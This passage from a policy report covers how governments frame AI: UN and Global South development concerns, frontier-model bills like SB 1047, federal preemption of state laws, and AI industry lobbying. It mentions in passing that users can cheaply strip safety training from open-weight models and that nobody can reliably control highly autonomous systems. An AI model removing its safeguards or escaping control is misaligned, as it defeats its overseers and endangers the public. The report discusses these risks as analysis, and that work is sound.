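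Enforcement is harder to reconcile with limited government. The pause letter asked regulators to track large pools of computing power, and a worldwide prohibition would require such tracking everywhere, perhaps for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with AI police and AI officials could ignore its citizens, and that giving the government more power to fix one problem can make people more dependent on the government. A government that took emergency control of all advanced AI to keep it from escaping would be well placed to cause the gradual version of the catastrophe.

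## Why do many Global South governments and the United Nations treat AI as a question of development and equity?

Only a few governments could take emergency control of advanced AI, because most countries have hardly any of it on their territory. Many Global South governments see this lack of AI as the main problem. They fear that AI will make other countries richer and more powerful while their own countries lack the computing power to run it, the skills to adapt it, data in their languages and a say in the rules.

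Suppose a health ministry wants nurses in rural clinics to be able to ask an AI model about drug doses. It buys a subscription from a foreign company, but half the clinics have no reliable internet connection. The model makes more mistakes in the nurses' language than in English, and nobody at the ministry can measure how many more. If the company raises its prices, or the company's government blocks the service, the clinics lose it. Even a good law against biased or dangerous AI would not solve most of these problems.

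Countries excluded from AI could also fall further behind over time. According to *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), from the UN's development agency, UNDP, poorer countries gradually caught up with richer ones through technology and trade for much of the last fifty years. UNDP warns that AI could reverse this because countries start from such different positions. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, suggests this might happen if machines do the work that companies now send to low-wage countries. UNCTAD also considers it unjust that the Global South supplies much of what AI needs, from content moderation to rare-earth metals, but has little influence over its direction.

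### The size of the gap

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are still offline (ITU, 2026). Its November figures show how much countries differ in the basic conditions for using AI.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| **People who use the internet** | 93% | 32% |
| **People within reach of a 5G network** | 86% | 4% |
| **People aged 10 and over with a mobile phone** | Over 95% | 57% |
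| **Monthly mobile data per subscription** | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the international target of 2 percent.

AI use is similarly uneven. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, but only about 5 percent do in many low-income ones. Yet nearly 70 percent of the world's AI users live in developing countries, a category that usually includes China and India. The widest gap in use is between the poorest countries and everybody else.

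The gap in computing power is between the United States and China and the rest of the world. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. Europe, Japan and the Gulf states share the remaining 10 percent with most of the Global South. Per person, the United States has roughly 140 times as much of this computing power as the world outside the two countries. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of ITU, said at an event reported by eTrade for all that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data capacity.

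The best-known figure on influence over AI rules comes from UNCTAD, which counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of seven major AI initiatives, such as the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's convention. Members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, drive most of the seven. The count is easy to misread because it leaves out the UN's own negotiations, in which all 193 member states can take part, and it is becoming outdated as many more countries have joined AI talks since 2024. But taking part is of limited use to a government without specialists to send, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

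The gap is real, but there is little evidence to test the forecast that it will widen the difference in incomes. The United Nations Panel points out that economists have mostly studied AI in advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Late adopters may also benefit from other people's spending. For example, a university in Dakar can download an open model, whose files anyone may copy and run, without paying to train it.

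### Capacity as well as access

UN officials increasingly argue that access is the wrong target. The Panel describes the divide as unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, which requires computing power, trained people and competent regulators. UNCTAD's *Digital development enters the AI age* similarly focuses on whether countries can turn access into firms, jobs and exports. Services that companies can deliver online make up 56 percent of services exports worldwide but only 16 percent in the least developed countries.

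In an Indian screening programme, AI has helped to check more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme saved thousands from losing their sight, but only because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. In a district without eye doctors, the same software would have diagnosed people, but few would have been treated.

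Serving more languages with AI takes similar groundwork. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test their models for a small fraction. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have enough online speakers, data and institutions for AI to serve them properly. Including these languages would take public datasets and tests that companies have little commercial reason to pay for.

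### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN also finds it easiest to deal with AI as a development issue. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and the 134 members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, hold more than two-thirds of the votes. UN agencies have run development programmes for decades. Governments that disagree about censorship or autonomous weapons can still support a text on training and internet access.

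In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding or covers military AI. The American resolution, adopted in March, had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, so every member state accepted a text containing President Biden's preferred phrase. In exchange, developing countries got a call for richer countries to help them share in AI's benefits.

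China's resolution, in July, was entirely about capacity-building and had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Chinese diplomats can quote against American export controls on chips, though the resolution does not mention them. The resolution stated developing countries' priorities more strongly but still provided no money.

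They gained institutions that September, when world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue in which every government could speak. Rich countries avoided a regulator, and they avoided compulsory contributions because the compact asked only for ideas about voluntary funding. An earlier UN advisory report had warned about the power of a few companies, but *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) says the compact largely left out that concern.

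The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The resolution gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and may not prescribe policy. Eight come from African countries, while the United States and China have two each. The Dialogue's mandate explicitly treats AI as a development issue. Under the mandate, quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the talks should help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to "closing the digital divides between and within countries".

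By then the American government had turned against UN involvement in AI governance. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

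The UN consultation held during the preparations drew over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result suggests that treating AI as a question of development and equity appeals more to governments than to the companies, researchers and campaigners who follow the subject.

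The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summed up the meeting by naming four areas of emerging agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, provided that countries build "capacity, not access alone"; the persistent gaps in infrastructure and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. The list does not include the possible loss of human control over AI, although the Panel had raised it and safe AI was one of the meeting's four themes.

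Opinions of the meeting differed. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some experts thought it was the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises already made in its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

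### Impact in New Delhi

India put development first at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The original summit, in Britain in 2023, had "safety" in its title.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) begins with the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares its benefits. One of its seven themes is whether people can trust AI systems. The other six cover skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and what the summit called "democratizing AI resources", which means making resources such as computing power cheaper and easier to get.

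The words "safety" and "rights" do not appear in the declaration. The closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, whereas safety also includes protecting people from the system. For example, a chatbot that nobody can hack may still recommend the wrong dose to a patient. The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and sets no deadlines for governments or companies.

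This weak wording probably helped to attract signatures. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 endorsers. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement, in Paris, so it may be as responsible as India for the silence on safety.

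### Africa, BRICS and China's offers

African governments had set out their own version in July 2024, when the African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy. The strategy treats AI mainly as a means to improve farming, health care, education and public services, and calls for investment in data, computing power and skills. But it also borrows a good deal from the ethics-and-rights frame, discussing bias, disinformation, lost jobs and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

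BRICS, a group made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of that governance, respect for each state's right to make its own rules, and wider access to technology, including open-source AI. The members face different problems, however, since China builds some of the world's best models and Ethiopia, another member, mostly has to import them.

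China presents itself as the country that will help developing countries catch up in AI. In 2024 it promised them ten AI workshops by the end of 2025, and joined Zambia in setting up a group at the UN to promote capacity-building. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

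Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western and few African countries had joined the organisation, which they described as mostly for show and lacking clear commitments. Some suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A government can keep using an open model because it can run the model on its own machines and the developer cannot take it back.

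People who are formally independent of the Chinese government also carry its message to the UN. One is Song Haitao, a Panel member who runs an AI institute in Shanghai. When he presented part of the Panel's work in Geneva, he said that China was systematically helping developing countries build AI capacity through the UN, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua.

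### When dependence is the problem

Most of these texts belong to what could be called the catching-up strand of the frame, which assumes that AI is worth having and that the injustice lies in being left out. Another strand, often called "data colonialism", holds that joining on the present terms is itself unjust. If an American company offered African universities free cloud computing, a minister who held the first view would welcome it, while a critic who held the second would expect the universities to build everything on that company's systems and later find that they could not afford to leave.

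The sociologist Nick Couldry and the communication scholar Ulises Mejias developed the idea in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies now treat the records of people's lives as a raw material that is free to take, much as European empires treated land and labour. The companies process it elsewhere, keep most of the profit and sell the results back. In their view, more internet access therefore means more extraction. They regard China as a centre of this system alongside the United States, so Chinese offers do not solve the problem.

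The comparison with colonialism has weaknesses. Colonial powers conquered and killed on a vast scale, while most people accept an app's terms to get something they want. People also still have their data after a company copies it, unlike a farmer whose land is taken. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the taking, not the violence. Their case is strongest where AI uses up something people cannot get back, such as their time. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to make OpenAI's systems safer.

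McNeil makes a similar criticism of the UN. The Panel recognises that a few companies and countries control AI, but McNeil argues that it still treats exclusion as the problem and so recommends more of what creates dependence. A country that builds its own data centre with local firms may still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A global AI fund could increase this dependence if technology companies contributed their own products. McNeil faults the Panel for not recommending ways to redistribute control, which is a little harsh because the Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

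No country is self-sufficient in AI. Even American companies depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer for advanced chips and on a Dutch one for the machines that make them. A country's dependence is therefore better judged by whether a supplier can cut it off and whether the country has an alternative. Governments had reason to consider this risk in 2026, when the American government temporarily held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Participants in a discussion described by Tanner and colleagues said that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains, have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

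Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, drew on both strands. It recorded volunteers reading aloud in their language, used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software, and refused to sell the data to outside companies. That took skilled staff and a community that trusted them, so the broadcaster needed capacity, the aim of the catching-up strand, to have independence, the aim of the other.

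### Does the frame neglect safety?

Critics of this view can cite the New Delhi declaration and the governments that ranked capacity-building ahead of safety. A catastrophe caused by AI would also harm countries that had no part in building it. Someone who takes that risk seriously may think that a conference about sharing AI more widely is discussing how to distribute an unsafe technology.

Supporters reply that most countries need capacity to ensure safety, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust the company that sells it. The United Nations Panel also reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may not cover local crimes. In East Africa, for example, a fraudster might use AI to target mobile money users in a local language that the developer never tested. The Panel therefore suggests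 national or regional AI safety institutes as part of capacity-building.

The UN's scientific Panel also considers catastrophic risks. It warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told UN News (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users.

This answers the objection for some kinds of capacity but not for others. Training regulators or testing models in Swahili makes nobody less safe, but spreading the most capable open models could, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot see or stop what users then do. The Panel acknowledges this problem and says it will matter more as open models become dangerous enough to threaten national infrastructure. A government that wanted independence from foreign suppliers would find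 those models especially attractive.

### Do the great powers just want votes?

There is plenty of reason to be suspicious of the partnerships that China and the United States propose, since each would make itself the senior partner. Africa alone has 54 votes in the General Assembly, and China wants them for its preferred rules on sovereignty and trade. The United States wants foreign customers to build on American chips and models. Experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together turn AI governance into a choice between two camps.

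However, poorer countries' needs, such as internet connections for clinics, exist whatever the great powers' motives, and these countries were making such demands long before either power competed to satisfy them. In the 1970s they campaigned at UNESCO for a "new world information order" because Western news agencies dominated the flow of news. At the UN's information society summits of 2003 and 2005, they asked for help to close the digital divide. Rivalry can also help the weaker side, because a country courted by both powers can ask each for better terms. The small number of African signatures in Shanghai suggests that governments do not simply join whatever a great power offers them.

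They have had less success getting money. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, promoted a Digital Solidarity Fund at the information society summits, but it depended on voluntary contributions, raised little and later closed. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. Lamanauskas estimates that Africa would need $2.6 trillion of investment by 2030 to close its infrastructure gap, nearly 900 times the fund's target.

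## Which policies does each frame make look natural, and which unthinkable?

Building data centres in Africa is an obvious policy to a minister who thinks the main problem is exclusion from AI. An official who wants to beat China might support them if they used American chips, and a researcher who fears losing control of AI might first ask what models people would train there. None of them has to reject the idea outright. A frame narrows the choice mostly by determining which questions policymakers have to answer about a policy and who gets to ask them.

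### How a frame narrows the choice

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of its newest model, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it, and a government has to decide whether to allow this. Officials who fear a catastrophe will want the company to show that the model is safe, while officials who fear losing a race will want objectors to show that it is dangerous. Evidence about a new model is thin, so the side that has to prove its case will probably lose.

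The frame also affects which ministry handles the issue. A defence ministry can classify its reasons and consult only people with security clearance, whereas a data protection regulator usually has to explain its decision, and a court may overturn it. Governments consult intelligence analysts and investors when they see a race, and machine-learning researchers when they worry about loss of control. A rights regulator might want to hear from a woman whose face someone put into pornography using an earlier open model, and a development ministry from engineers in Dakar who would use the new model.

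An official who wants the world to build on American AI could point to ten million downloads abroad as a success. A safety official succeeds when no disaster happens, which is hard to show to a budget committee. The frames also allow different amounts of time. A two-year study of a model's risks may seem a reasonable delay if a mistake would be permanent, but it amounts to a refusal if a rival is six months behind.

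People disagree just as much about who should decide. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction, with Andreessen's accelerationist manifesto and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute founded by Gebru of the *Gender Shades* study. They examined each text's view of the future, whose interests matter, the role of science and how much people can still change. On their reading, MIRI would rely on technical experts and global coordination, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR on the communities that AI affects. DAIR wants researchers to pay these communities and involve them from the first idea to publication.

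Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each describes a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy, which makes milder options look pointless. The word "deterministic" is a little strong, since a doctor who says that an infection will kill without treatment is not a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order triggered oversight at 10²⁶ computing operations, as though size were a reliable measure of danger. They would rather have governments record actual harms, compensate victims and keep adjusting the rules, but they concede that this may not work for a catastrophe that leaves no second chance.

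One text per group is a small sample. Carlsmith, whose estimates of the risk were far lower, would fit badly into a category defined by MIRI's near-certainty. The study also does not trace how such ideas reach officials. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that would take interviews with the people involved.

### Six policies through four frames

The table shows what each frame implies for six policies. These are inferences from the logic of the frames, and individual supporters often disagree.

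| | Ethics-and-rights | Race | Catastrophic-risk | Development-and-equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias audits** | Natural: they give victims evidence | A cost, unless they help to sell the product | Harmless, but they look for the wrong danger | Useful if they cover local languages and groups |
| **Licences for frontier models** | A poor fit, since small systems also hurt people | Nearly unthinkable if they slow companies at home | Natural: the developer must prove safety first | Suspect: they could protect rich countries' firms |
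| **A pause in training** | Beside the point, though a ban on some uses is natural | Unthinkable while the rival continues | Natural, if inspectors can check it | Either time to catch up or a way to freeze the gap |
| **Chip export controls** | Relevant mainly to sales for surveillance | Natural against a rival, costly with other customers | Useful: fewer places can train dangerous models | Hard to accept: they turn exclusion into policy |
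| **Open release of weights** | Helps outside scrutiny, but also abusers | Spreads national technology, but also arms the rival | Nearly unthinkable for the most dangerous models | Natural: no supplier can take the model back |
| **Shared computing for poorer countries** | Good if the people affected have a say in its use | A way to win customers and allies | Fine for small models, worrying for the largest | Natural |

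People who agree on little else support export controls on chips. A race supporter wants China to have fewer chips. A safety researcher may want fewer places where anyone could train a dangerous model, and chips are easier to count than ideas or programmers. The two would disagree if China offered to stop training larger models and admit inspectors in exchange for an end to the controls. The safety researcher would gladly accept, but the race supporter would be giving up an advantage. The controls may also achieve less than either hopes. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to get good results from less computing power.

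Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, which appeals to governments that want independence and alarms people who fear misuse. Abiri cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models. People who frame AI as a race disagree about open weights. The White House's 2025 plan encourages open American models because they could become global standards, but Chinese companies can download them too.

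Licensing frontier models is popular with people who fear catastrophe, but it does little to address the concerns of many rights campaigners. For example, COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict reoffending, would never have needed such a licence.

### California's SB 1047

A similar objection helped to defeat SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public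 computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which applied a remedy from the development-and-equity frame within one rich state.

Much of the argument was about what developers should have to prove. An early version asked them for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. In August, legislators changed this to "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. They also dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill.

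The bill's opponents used several frames. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make the rules because AI matters to national security. Google and Meta also opposed it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would harm university researchers and open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected discrimination and deepfakes.

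The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The amended version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He mentioned California's lead in AI in his veto message, but much of his reasoning was closer to the ethics-and-rights frame. He objected that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether they made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. It is hard to know whether these reasons or the industry's lobbying influenced him more, but he signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month.

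A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model, the restriction that had looked unacceptable in 2024.

### The fight over state AI laws

By then Congress had nearly taken such decisions away from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to Abiri, OpenAI had told the White House in March that state rules could weaken national security, and Google had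 asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

*Framing AI Regulation in Congress* (Listokin, 2026) studied transcripts of the hearings and floor debates on the moratorium. Republicans emphasised competitiveness and national security, while Democrats talked about privacy, equity, child safety and improper procedure. Members paid the moratorium little sustained attention, perhaps because it was a small part of an enormous bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

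The moratorium failed in the Senate partly because Republicans disagreed about it. Several Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting both groups, but she soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost.

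The administration then tried to override state laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC, a privacy and civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws this way.

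Colorado passed its act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring. Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removes many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

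Minnesota has so far kept its ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and faced no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling leaves the free-speech question largely open, and xAI has appealed.

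In Congress, the main proposals now combine limits on state regulation with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

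In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the broader draft. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add duties for developers in those three areas, but they could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising, in a single sentence, to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead.

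By the end of November 2026, Congress had still not enacted the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to move to a Democratic House in January, which should help Trahan's version, but the Senate and the president would also have to accept it.

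### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, regards the ten-year moratorium as the purest example of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters would give up safety rules now, win the AI race and write the rules later from a position of strength. If every leading country reasons this way, they all end up with weak rules and dangerous technology, which is why the article's title plays on "mutually assured destruction". Abiri argues that the policy rests on three false premises.

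1. A lead gained by cutting rules will last. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process, which suggests to Abiri that clear procedures can make development faster.
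3. Being first makes a country safer even with weaker safeguards. Abiri replies that models leak and spread, so rivals and criminals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities.

The second premise has the weakest evidence. The drug figures show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that companies would be slower with no regulator at all. Abiri also reports that Baidu, a Chinese company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while officials assessed it. If leads last only months, a country could lose its lead during a delay that long. Abiri would answer that such a brief lead is not worth much, which is persuasive for chatbots but less so if the first country to reach superintelligence could keep everyone else from catching up.

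The American cases only partly fit the thesis. Abiri thinks that linking AI leadership to national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", but the Senate resisted it, largely because of concerns about children, musicians and the powers of states. In California, the argument about competitiveness mattered, but so did the objection that SB 1047 targeted the wrong systems. Colorado is a better example, since the state weakened its law under pressure from an administration that wants to win the AI race. Still, the companies and officials attacking state laws do not always mention China. In Minnesota, for example, xAI's case is about free speech.

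Race arguments seem to have changed the kind of regulation lawmakers pursue more than they have prevented regulation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on disclosure, and neither requires a licence. People who want to win a race can accept a report on catastrophic risks more easily than a government power to block their product. Supporters of the race frame also favour some heavy regulation, including export controls, and the Trump administration itself has sought access to leading models before their release.

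The word "mutually" needs evidence from outside the United States, and that evidence is mixed. China's final rules on generative AI in 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, which Abiri treats as a version of the same sacrifice. But the rules kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Abiri elsewhere cites them to show that China is no regulatory "wild west". The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules in 2026 fits the thesis somewhat better, because lawmakers cited cost as one reason. They also cited practical delays, which would have existed without a race.

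## Who promotes which frame, and what do they gain?

Lawmakers usually weaken or postpone AI rules after someone has asked them to. Many of the people who ask for this have a financial stake in how officials define the problem, as do some who ask for stricter rules. The table lists the main promoters of each frame. The last column shows what they could plausibly gain, which may not be why they promote it.

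| Promoter | Frame they use most | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| **AI developers** | Race; at some companies also catastrophic-risk | One federal rulebook, government contracts, permits and power for data centres |
| **Chip makers** | Race, with exports as the way to win | Freedom to sell abroad |
| **Investors** | Race | Light rules and more valuable companies |
| **Defence and security agencies** | Race | Bigger budgets and early access to models |
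| **Rights groups** | Ethics-and-rights | Enforceable laws, grants, influence over regulators |
| **Safety organisations and their funders** | Catastrophic-risk | Mandatory testing, grants, posts in government |
| **Unions** | Ethics-and-rights | Jobs and bargaining power |
| **Churches** | Ethics-and-rights; some also catastrophic-risk | Moral authority on a new question |
| **Global South governments and UN agencies** | Development-and-equity | Investment, a say in the rules, wider mandates |

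### Lobbying and election money

American companies' spending is the easiest to trace, because federal law requires them to report what they pay lobbyists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

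The newer companies are quickly catching up with Google and Microsoft in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at around $6.5 million and $5 million. These figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* on the Norwegian site Digi.no. They cover lobbying on all issues, so Google's total includes a good deal unrelated to AI.

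Far more money goes to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave to political groups before the November 2026 congressional elections. Some went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The rest went to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

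Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that its backers mainly want to block state AI rules. Public First started some months later to counter it, and says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

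The two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that $21.3 million of this went toward supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly. He lost in June. Since both sides spent heavily, his defeat is weak evidence of what the money achieved. Bores thinks the spending mostly drew attention to AI as an issue.

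After that the industry became much more cautious. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races but reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area.

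Nearly all the money spent on influencing AI policy appears to come from people with a stake in AI companies, but they disagree about which rules they want. Anthropic has asked for more regulation than OpenAI has, and it spent more on lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First's budget also shows that a campaigner quoted by POGO exaggerated in saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

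### Who sold the race?

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed US–China race. A companion article in Transformer sets out much of the argument and traces how companies have used the threat of China to ask for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation, often at different times and sometimes all at once.

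Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was an early example. When senators questioned him in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. In August 2026 he was still calling for steps to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

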